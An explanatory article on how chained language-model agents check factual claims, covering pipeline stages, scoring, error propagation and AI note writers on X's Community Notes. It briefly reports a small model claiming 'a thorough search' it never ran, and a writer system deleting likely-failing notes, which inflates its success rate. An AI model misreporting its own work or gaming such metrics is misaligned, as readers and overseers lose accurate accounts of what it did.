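# Automated fact-checking by chained LLM agents and how it fails

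## How a chain of agents checks a claim

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true and to show the evidence. Many current systems rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of the text they receive. Designers often divide the work among several calls to such a model. One call splits the claim, others search for evidence and judge it, and another writes the verdict. In this field, an agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and often tools such as web search, and that acts over one or more steps. A pipeline is a chain of agents, each working on what earlier ones produced.

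### Fact-checkers and language models

The stages imitate what journalists do by hand. When the actor Sean Connery died on 31 October 2020, an image of a letter he had purportedly written in December 1998 spread on Facebook. In it, he angrily told Steve Jobs that he would not appear in an Apple advertisement. In *Fake Sean Connery letter to Steve Jobs spreads*, a PolitiFact check, O'Rourke (2020) traced the letter to a 2011 story on Scoopertino, a satirical news site about Apple, and rated the letter False. Three days later, in *Did Sean Connery Write A 1998 Letter To Steve Jobs*, Atienza (2020) reached the same verdict for Check Your Fact, another fact-checking site.

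It is fairly rare for fact-checkers to settle a claim by tracing it to a satirist. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) draws on 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and records how the journalists checked them. Depending on the portion of the dataset, they identified a satirical source in 2 to 4% of cases, used written evidence in 79 to 89%, and consulted experts or the people involved in 27 to 30%.

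A language model without tools can't use any of these methods. It answers from memory, which is limited to what it learned before its training cutoff. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected facts that had changed after the tested models' cutoffs and turned them into claims, some current and some out of date. GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, judged 55.7% of these correctly from memory, excluding those it declined to judge, which is close to chance. With web search, it reached 97.5%.

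Older claims also cause trouble because a model may remember them from training. On a portion of AVeriTeC with claims from 2020, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct 53.2% of the time with no evidence, while InFact, a pipeline built on the same model, was correct 72.4% of the time with retrieval. A model working from memory can also make up evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave the Connery claim to a small Llama model with no search tool. Its output still mentioned "a thorough search" and ended with the verdict "Not Enough Evidence".

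Retrieval, which means searching the web or a fixed collection for documents relevant to a claim, fixes much of this, but it does not guarantee a sound answer. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken the job on 1 March. DeVerna and Yan (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their score on average. PolitiFact's ratings were also the answer key, so this result is a poor measure of how well the models weigh evidence,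 but it shows how much they depend on receiving the right page.

### The stages

Agent pipelines add steps to a basic plan, "retrieve, then verify", which Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, credit to the 2018 FEVER task. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had people write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Their system found relevant articles, picked sentences from them and decided whether those sentences supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. It labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence.

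The chain begins by extracting a list of checkable statements from an article, speech or post. In *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026), the extracting agent combines three tools. One looks for names, places, dates and sums of money, another parses the grammar for sentences that assert something, and a language model lists factual claims while leaving out opinion and speculation. Each claim must also make sense on its own. AVeriTeC's guidelines turn "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" into a sentence about Nigeria, because the claim can't be checked without knowing who "we" refers to. From the Facebook image, this stage should produce a claim like "Sean Connery turned down an Apple commercial in a letter to Steve Jobs."

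The next step is to split the claim into sub-claims that can each be checked separately, often written as questions. The splitting agent in TRUST Agents also returns a logical formula, so that "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024" counts as true only if every part holds. The Connery claim has no "and", but it still contains several questions. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses the claim as its example, gives the most important one: what type of source first published the story of the letter? A splitter might add whether Apple ever approached Connery and whether either side confirmed it.

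In the search stage, the agent turns a sub-claim into queries and retrieves passages of text. TRUST Agents splits its documents into passages of about 160 words and scores each one, giving 60% of the weight to words shared with the claim and 40% to similarity of meaning. It then favours variety among the top passages, since the best-scoring ones often paraphrase one another.

The choice of query matters in the Connery case. Asking who first published the letter leads to Scoopertino, whose article of 19 June 2011, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, drew on an equally fictional book about the birth of the iMac. Searching for the whole claim favours the many pages that repeated it. The Drum's *Fake Sean Connery letter to Steve Jobs leads to Twittermania* (2011) recounts that one Twitter user linked to a separate page with the letter, and thousands passed it on without realising it was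 fake. The film site JoBlo retold the episode as fact, from Apple's slow sales to Connery's reply, in nearly the same words as the claim, and only later put a correction at the top. A whole-claim search today may well also turn up PolitiFact or Snopes, but a checker working in the first hours of the letter's fame could not have counted on that.

The judging agent receives a sub-claim with its passages and returns, for each passage, a label (supports, contradicts or insufficient), a confidence score and short reasons. The JoBlo story, without its correction, supports the claim, and so does the Scoopertino article if the agent takes it at face value. The Scoopertino article counts as evidence against the claim only if the agent knows that the site makes up its news (its motto is "All the news that's fit to fabricate"), and an agent that sees only a passage from the middle of the article may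 not learn this.

The adjudicator, which may be another agent or a fixed voting rule, then combines the separate judgements into one verdict. AVeriTeC's annotators labelled a two-part claim as refuted if one part was false and the other lacked evidence, and as lacking enough evidence if one part was true and the other lacked evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' own software used a cruder rule, labelling a claim "conflicting evidence" whenever it had both supporting and refuting evidence. Even when human annotators had selected the evidence, that label was right only about 10% of the time it appeared. The same rule would mislabel the Connery claim, because several retellings support it and the satire counts against it. The correct verdict is still "refuted", because the retellings have no source except the satire.

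Finally, a writing agent turns the verdict, the passages and the reasons into an explanation with citations. In this example, a good explanation would name Scoopertino as the origin, state that the site publishes satire, and link to the article so readers can check.

### Verdicts and scores

Most of these systems use AVeriTeC's four labels or similar ones. "Supported" and "refuted" mean that the evidence backs or contradicts the claim. "Not enough evidence" covers cases such as the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier one, but records of it might not be online. Giving this label instead of guessing is called abstaining. "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" covers both real disagreement between sources and claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run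 unopposed.

The choice between labels depends partly on each dataset's conventions. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", AVeriTeC's guidelines allow "refuted", because so much is known about the singer and none of it suggests she is Canadian. FEVER's guidelines recommend "not enough information", because a Colombian may hold a second citizenship. The same answer could therefore be right on one test and wrong on the other.

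Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. It flatters a system when one label dominates, as "refuted" does in AVeriTeC, because journalists tend to pick false claims to check. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For a single label, precision is the share of the system's uses of it that are right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving it that the system catches. F1 combines the two:

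F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For example, suppose two hypothetical checkers label the same 100 claims, which are in roughly AVeriTeC's proportions. Checker A answers "refuted" every time, while checker B tries to tell the labels apart.

| True label | Claims | A: times used / right | A: F1 | B: times used / right | B: F1 |
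|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 61 | 100 / 61 | 0.76 | 48 / 38 | 0.70 |
| Supported | 24 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 26 / 15 | 0.60 |
| Conflicting evidence | 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 13 / 4 | 0.38 |
| Not enough evidence | 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 13 / 4 | 0.40 |

Both checkers have an accuracy of 61%, but their macro-F1 scores are 0.19 and 0.52. GPT-4o scored 53.2% from memory, which is lower than checker A would have scored on the same claims without reading them.

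### How errors travel

A chain of agents can go wrong at more points than a single answer can, but it also has more chances to recover. He and colleagues point out that a bad answer to one sub-question need not make the verdict wrong, because the answers to the others can contradict it. Bakke and Heggelund tested the effect of a deliberate slant in HerO, a pipeline in which a model writes an imaginary fact-checking article and then searches for real documents that resemble it. They told the model to write in favour of each claim, against it, or evenly. For the Connery claim, the favourable version cited a "2008 biography" of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, whose book came out in 2011. About half of the retrieved documents changed with the slant, but the share of claims given each verdict changed by at most 4 percentage points. These stable totals suggest that a later stage compensated for the slant,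 but they are limited evidence of robustness because changes on individual claims could have cancelled out.

More often, the later stages can do little to make up for poor evidence. Verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence that human annotators had judged right for each claim. The problem can start even earlier, with the questions used to search for evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 AVeriTeC claims by hand. Searches on the claim and on machine-written questions found useful evidence for 9 of them, while the annotators' questions would have found it for 16.

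Errors also enter when one agent passes its output to the next, often as a summary without the original pages. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) gives an example of a successful handoff. Its pipeline, HerO 2, summarised the Snopes page on the Connery letter and kept the fact that the letter came from a satirical article. The page's opening sentence mentions only a "purported" letter that reached the internet in 2011, so a summary that stopped there would have left out the detail that decides the case. In some designs, later steps cannot recover such a detail. In the pipeline from *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one step condenses the title and snippet of the top search result, and the step that decides the verdict receives only the condensed version.

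Three failures are especially hard for a later agent to notice because each makes poor evidence look better than it is. Circular sourcing means counting several reports that share one origin as separate confirmations. Business Insider fell for the Connery letter, JoBlo retold it and thousands of people retweeted it, but they all relied on one source, Scoopertino. Citation laundering means presenting a weakly sourced claim as established because the weakness of its source was lost in the retelling. JoBlo ended its article with "Source: Scoopertino" but didn't mention that Scoopertino is satire, so an agent that then cites JoBlo appears to have support from a film news site. False consensus is agreement among agents on a wrong conclusion. Five agents that all read the same retellings may vote unanimously for "supported", but their vote is no better evidence about the letter than one agent's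 opinion would be.

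## Fact-checking agents in use, and how well they do

The largest deployment of fact-checking agents is on X. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X let the first AI writer join in September 2025, and by May 2026 the news site Indicator was calling the programme the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study how these agents perform on real posts, which few other deployments allow.

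### How an AI note comes about

AI writers receive posts through four feeds. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the feeds as they stood in June 2026 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They are reporting on their own work, as engineers on the programme who also built its largest AI writer. The smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day, and a post enters it after several users have pressed "Request a Community Note". The largest averaged about 24,400 a day, because a post can enter it after a single indirect sign of doubt, such as a reply asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?"

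Waiting for more requests makes it more likely that a post deserves a note, but it takes longer. The median post was ten hours old in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest. Delay has long been a weakness of the programme. According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

Before its notes go to raters, a new writer must pass three automatic checks, none of which tests whether a note is true. The checks cover its 50 latest submissions. At least 95% of these notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

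After that, X limits each writer's daily output according to its record with raters:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500. Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count, so a writer isn't penalized for choosing obscure posts.

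Whoever runs an AI note writer decides how it researches and drafts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a short chain of agents for three months. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then used this research to decide whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to see them as misleading, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The same model wrote the notes, whose links, length and ClaimOpinion score were then checked. It did no searching of its own, so it depended on the evidence the Grok model had found.

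X's own entry, the Community Writer, is a longer chain. A conventional classifier first predicts, from a post's content, author and engagement, whether a note on it could succeed. Two versions of Grok then research the remaining posts, using the web and everything public on X. For each post, each version either declines to write a note or drafts up to three. One version is a general model with long instructions, and the other, CN Grok, has had extra training on notes that people found helpful.

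ClaimOpinion picks the best draft note from each version, and three other agents can reject it. The first predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. The second compares it with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, looking for repeated mistakes. The third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For instance, if a note says a photo is old, the cited page must contain the identical photo.

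After submitting notes, the system checks for new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Over four weeks in June, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The classifier kept 116,649 of them, Grok drafted notes on 76,787, and the system submitted notes on 8,981. Raters found notes on 946 of these posts helpful enough to display.

Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, involve people earlier, while the note is still being written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. When a contributor with a good record flags a post, Grok reads the post, its comments and any existing notes, and drafts a new note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system then decides whether to revise the draft, and it replaces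 the draft more readily if raters have found it unhelpful. The note locks after two weeks without a change.

De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes up to 5 May 2026. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and it rarely adopted judgements about what the programme's policy should be. Human feedback made the notes more helpful on average, and suggestions that disputed a draft's main claim helped most, though this comparison rests on only 285 revisions. But collaborative notes were less likely to be displayed than notes by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few contributors rated them. The display rates are also hard to compare because most collaborative notes were on posts with no other note.

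### How many notes AI writes

AI's share of displayed notes has been higher than its share of submitted notes in every period for which both figures exist. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Purnell (2026) counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 7,901 in the first three weeks of March 2026, which was only 12.7% of the notes submitted in March. Indicator put AI's share of displayed notes at an average of 11% in December and about 18% in early January. By mid-May, an online tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, put that share at 53.6%, including collaborative notes.

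| Period | AI share of submitted notes | AI share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% | – | Purnell |
| December 2025 | 5.6% | about 11% | Purnell; Indicator |
| January 2026 | 9.9% | about 18% | Purnell; Indicator |
| March 2026 | 12.7% | – | Purnell |
| Mid-May 2026 | – | 53.6%, with collaborative notes | *Helpful Community Notes on X* |
| June 2026 | 41%, Community Writer alone | 52%, Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |
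| September 2026 | – | 55%, Community Writer alone | DiResta |

The September figure comes from DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, who also reported that the Community Writer's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes that month. Outsiders had not known that most published AI notes came from X itself, in a programme meant to take decisions about notes away from the platform. When Indicator found in May that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of visible notes, it attributed them to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

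Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface, entry checks and quotas as its competitors. DiResta accepts that human raters still make the final decision, but points to advantages outside those rules. Corrective information is often in another post on X, and X's engineers can search posts for free, while outsiders must pay for access. X also has the resources to draft many notes that fail, and in June its accounts drafted about 240,000 notes to get about 3,600 helpful ones.

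Much of the AI output adds to what people write. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from a human writer, and 30% had none from an AI. Purnell found that people kept submitting between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Those data end in March, before the Community Writer came to dominate, so they don't show whether volunteers write less when an AI usually writes a note before they do.

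### Comparing AI notes with human notes

A fair comparison of AI and human notes requires notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's pipeline published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes a total of 108,169 ratings. In the raw counts, 13.07% of the AI notes were displayed, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

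The two groups did not compete on equal terms, though, because an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22. X's scoring method also pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can fail even if everyone who sees it approves.

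Li and Bakker tried to remove the effect of timing in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X's data places each rater on a scale that roughly matches political leaning. After allowing for differences between raters and between notes, AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among neutral raters and 0.095 higher among left-leaning ones. The advantage among right-leaning raters was only 0.012, although the paper describes AI notes as doing better across the political spectrum.

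The second analysis recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With these scores, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have been displayed, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a related comparison, 71.0% of raters who had judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating. The rest preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time. Nobody knows which note these raters read first, and what they learned from it may have changed how they judged the second.

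Purnell's figures look far more favourable to AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But the AI and human notes were on different posts. AI writers choose from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, while people also write many notes on cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly leave alone. People can also submit notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, which X's interface doesn't allow AI writers to do. The choice of posts probably explains some of Purnell's gap, since the AI advantage disappears in Li and Bakker's raw figures for posts that had both kinds of note.

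Purnell also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of helpful notes among those that received a final verdict:

verdict success rate = helpful / (helpful + not helpful)

Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of those written by AI (5,673 of 6,391) were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of those written by people. This measure is meant to separate quality from the shortage of raters, but it leaves out the large majority of notes, which never get a verdict. Some of those have plenty of ratings and lack only agreement between the two political sides. A writer can also raise its rate by deleting notes that are about to fail, as the Community Writer does. Counting deleted notes, DiResta found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts were rated helpful. That rate was similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

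Raters' reasons are more informative than the totals. In Li and Bakker's data, raters gave AI notes more credit than human notes for good sources and neutral language, and made fewer complaints about bias or speculation. Ratings from the site Media Bias/Fact Check partly support their view of the sources. On its 0-to-5 scale of factual reporting, sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. But the site had ratings for only 57.9% of the AI links and 38.4% of the human ones, and many of the unrated links led to social media.

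Raters' most distinctive complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. On shared posts, raters chose this tag in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes. They often chose it when the pipeline had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally and corrected it. AI notes seem to do well when they tell readers that a post is a joke instead of refuting it. Purnell found that 25.9% of AI notes mentioning satire or jokes reached display, against 6.6% of comparable human notes.

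### What the ratings measure

The scoring method looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The method estimates all these quantities from the ratings, without information about anyone's politics. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the raters form two equal camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a slant of 0.5 accounts for all the ratings and the note's score is 0. If both camps rate another note 1, its slant is 0 and its score is 0.5. Only the second note would appear, though half the raters approved of the first.

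This protects readers from notes that please only one side, but it doesn't test whether a note is true, because facts and sources affect the result only through raters' opinions of them. A false note could therefore pass if it appeals to both sides. An accurate note can also fail. In 2026, influencers used screenshots of a changing results page on the Associated Press website to claim that ballot counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election was rigged against Spencer Pratt. The news agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this, and both people and AI writers proposed notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that none of them passed the rating process.

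The ratings can still correlate with accuracy, and earlier evidence suggests that they did. In a study published in 2024, before AI writers joined, medical professionals judged 97 to 98% of the notes they examined about Covid-19 vaccines accurate. The study covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, where Li and Bakker's pipeline also had some of its clearest advantages. The pipeline's advantage was minimal on posts about AI-generated content, where a checker often needs special tools to detect a fake.

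Raters saw little difference in correctness between AI and human notes. Among the less favourable ratings in Li and Bakker's study, 24.0% of those for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes called the note incorrect. Purnell's figures for unhelpful ratings were 31.9% and 31.6%. The advantage raters saw in AI notes was therefore mainly better sourcing and a calmer tone. CN Grok's training favours the same qualities because it rewards what raters liked before, and it cannot correct kinds of error that raters overlook.

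A false note can also do harm even if raters never approve it. The Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a clip of large crowds in Boston that the broadcaster MSNBC posted during the "No Kings" protests of October 2025. An AI-drafted note wrongly dated the clip to 2017. Raters never approved the draft for publication, and only some users could see it. Screenshots spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. People then accused MSNBC of manipulation because of the note.

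### Checking claims less than a day old

Professional fact-checkers offer a more direct test of a verdict than helpfulness ratings do. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) compares its system, RealTiCheck, with seven professional fact-checkers. RealTiCheck is a chain in which language models handle narrow tasks and a web search supplies news articles. It judges the articles and combines the results into a verdict that the evidence either supports the claim or does not. The second verdict covers both false claims and claims that have no good evidence yet, so the system doesn't separate refutation from abstention.

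RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Using only mainstream news as evidence improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, while using only documents relevant to the claim improved it more, by 14.7%. Doing both improved it by 19.1%. A mainstream filter has limits in a case like the Connery letter, where it would drop Scoopertino and could keep Business Insider, which fell for the hoax.

For the live test, the seven professionals checked 174 claims over six days. Each claim was less than 24 hours old, and the professionals judged it on the evidence available at the time. This makes the test harder and more realistic than one on old claims, which often already have fact-checks online. The verdicts are also less certain because later evidence may overturn them, so the scores measure agreement with professionals working under the same constraints.

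RealTiCheck labels a claim supported when the share of evidence in its favour reaches a threshold the user can set. Its precision on supported claims was 0.88 at a threshold of 75%. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. A newsroom might use the high threshold for routine work and the low one during an election, when missing a claim does more harm.

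Arya and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a chosen threshold. This is probably because early coverage is patchy. Suppose the claim is that three people died in an explosion, and a search returns eight articles about it. Three give that number, and five were published before anyone knew the death toll. A majority vote would reject the claim as unsupported, although no article contradicts it, while a 25% threshold would accept it. But a low threshold is risky because it would also accept the claim if the three articles had all copied one police statement.

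### An overnight agent and everyday chatbots

In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), Mike Caulfield, who teaches and writes about checking online information, describes an agent he built in about a month and tuned on a couple of hundred examples. He gave it 82 new photos from X, and overnight it wrote a check of each one, with links.

One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found a company announcement dating that version's North American release to June 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photo from a film set in Melbourne, in which he wears a black T-shirt and a checked skirt.

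This is impressive work, and even an experienced checker would find the Xbox detail hard to spot. But only Caulfield judged the 82 results, and he gives no error rate. He says many of the checks relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar images, as much human fact-checking does. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand for a few photos. He also writes that the output "requires human validation", and his prediction is accordingly narrower than his title. He expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process that AI largely carries out in batches.

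Three months earlier, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, had published much less encouraging results. Its staff asked AI chatbots about fakes and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out. Several models answered with misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had written about the claim. A year before, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) had reported the same weakness. Full Fact searched with screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked, and for at least ten of them Google's AI summaries did not flag the problem.

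Chatbots did better in another test from the same week. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. They concluded that the tools did "surprisingly well". Full Fact's fakes included images, which a text search can't easily trace, while NPR's questions concerned state propaganda that NewsGuard had already fact-checked.

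Full Fact's results do little to refute Caulfield, because the two tested different kinds of system. The chatbots and Google's image summaries are single assistants that reply to one question, usually within seconds. Walters and colleagues' PayPal example showed how little such an assistant may do before it answers. Caulfield gave his agent all night and instructions he had refined for this one task. It isn't clearly a chain of agents, though, since he describes one agent running a loop and mentions no separate roles. The Community Writer, Li and Bakker's pipeline and RealTiCheck are full chains. No one has yet run all of these systems on the same claims, so it isn't known how much of the difference in results comes from dividing the work and how much from longer searches or better instructions.

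### Tools in the hands of fact-checkers

Chains that people supervise at each step are closer to what Caulfield predicts. DiResta, a researcher who has studied several election cycles, built one for the 2026 US midterms. It watches for requests for notes about elections and uses several models to sort posts, draft corrections and check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to raters.

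She found that her bot often couldn't get to the evidence. State and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, and election officials may post their explanations on Facebook or X, where the bot can't necessarily read them. It has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere and then cite that version, so any mistake in it may end up in the note. During a fast-moving rumour there may be nothing to cite, because someone first has to find out what happened. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* is another experimenter's public log of a bot's daily work, showing how it reads posts and looks for evidence.

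Fact-checking organisations have tended to use AI to find claims but leave the verdicts to people. During the June 2024 European Parliament election, the Danish fact-checkers at Tjekdet tried a tool that transcribes live speech, identifies the speakers and picks out claims to check. It caught some important claims they would otherwise have missed. Full Fact sells software for this kind of monitoring to other organisations, but as of 2025 its own journalists wrote every article it published.

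Automated checkers rely on this human work as well. Reuters, the BBC and Snopes are among the sources that AI note writers cite most. According to Miller and colleagues, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes on already documented misinformation were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that community systems could cover more than professionals could and spot new claims sooner. They also complained of uneven quality, bias and slow publication. AI writers have already increased the speed and number of notes, but the interviewees worried about factual errors and wanted people to review what the AI wrote.

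## Splitting a claim into parts that can be checked

A pipeline can choose its questions about a claim before it retrieves any evidence or while it is gathering evidence. InFact, the pipeline that judged 72.4% of AVeriTeC claims correctly with GPT-4o, writes a list of sub-questions first, then looks for an answer to each and judges the claim from the answers. DEFAME, which the same team adapted to make InFact, chooses its questions as the evidence comes in.

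### Planning ahead or step by step

In *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024), a planning agent picks among four tools. One searches for web pages, one searches for images, one finds other pages that carry the same picture, and one guesses the country where a photo was taken. The pipeline adds a summary of what it finds to a running report, reasons about the claim and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the agent reads the report so far and plans again, for up to three rounds.

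Braun and colleagues removed parts of DEFAME to see which ones mattered. A single round of planned searches often gathered too little evidence, and limiting the system to one round reduced accuracy from 59.2% to 47.7% on MOCHEG, a collection of real claims with text and image evidence, and from 69.7% to 63.3% on a set of more recent claims. Replacing the planner with a fixed schedule that used every tool once lowered accuracy by only 0.5 and 1.7 points, but made the checks more expensive. With the planner, DEFAME can also stop too early. It sometimes accepted a claim as soon as it found any image that fitted the words, even if it wasn't the image in question.

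InFact exists because the AVeriTeC competition scores a system's questions and answers as well as its verdicts. It won the competition against 20 other systems, and its accuracy was about the same as DEFAME's. But its results depend heavily on the model that runs it. When Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran InFact on four small open models in *From Verdict to Process*, its accuracy ranged from 14.8% to 56.9%.

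Some claims are hard to break into good questions in advance. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, give the example of a claim that the author of *The Shame of the Cities* died before the author of *L'Opoponax*. Their pipeline, RAV, has to ask who wrote each book before it can ask when Lincoln Steffens and Monique Wittig died. One agent writes the questions, a second answers them from the evidence, and a third chooses the label. Each question either asks for a missing fact or checks a complete statement, such as whether *The Shame of the Cities* exposed organised crime in Minneapolis. The first agent stops when it has enough answers or has asked ten questions.

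Shukla and colleagues also tested a version that wrote all its questions at once. The table gives macro-F1 for both versions and for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, judging each claim directly. Every setup received the evidence instead of searching for it, so search errors don't affect the scores.

| Dataset | Direct judgement | All questions at once | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER (claims that combine several Wikipedia articles) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
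| FEVEROUS (Wikipedia text and tables) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| RAWFC (news claims) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| LIAR-RAW (political claims) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Asking one question at a time worked best on HOVER, where one answer often supplies the name needed for the next question. It did worst on RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, where the evidence was the fact-checkers' own explanation, which often reveals the verdict. A model that reads the whole explanation can use that information, but RAV's labelling agent sees only the questions and answers. The version that asked all questions at once also benefited from a majority vote over three runs.

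To remove the hints, Shukla and colleagues deleted the fact-checkers' commentary from the evidence for 2,982 PolitiFact claims. RAV then scored 0.416, compared with 0.316 for the direct judgement and 0.226 for HiSS, an older splitting method. The paper's headline gain of 57.5% is the average of RAV's relative gains of 31% over the direct judgement and 84% over HiSS. The 31% gain is a better measure of what RAV's questions add.

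### What a split can lose

A part may lose the context needed to understand it. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) show a model splitting a sentence about Robert Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882. One part reads "The bacterium was discovered in 1882." A search agent that receives only this part can't identify the bacterium. Writing the full name into every part would fix this example, but the more context each part includes, the less splitting simplifies the task. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the parts for the search, then scoring the evidence again against the full claim.

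A split can also leave out the point of the claim. Hu and colleagues give another example, the claim that other countries have proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine as a Covid drug. The model split this into three parts: other countries have proved something, the regulator withdrew its approval, and people considered hydroxychloroquine a Covid drug. A fact-checker could confirm all three without checking whether the regulator was wrong.

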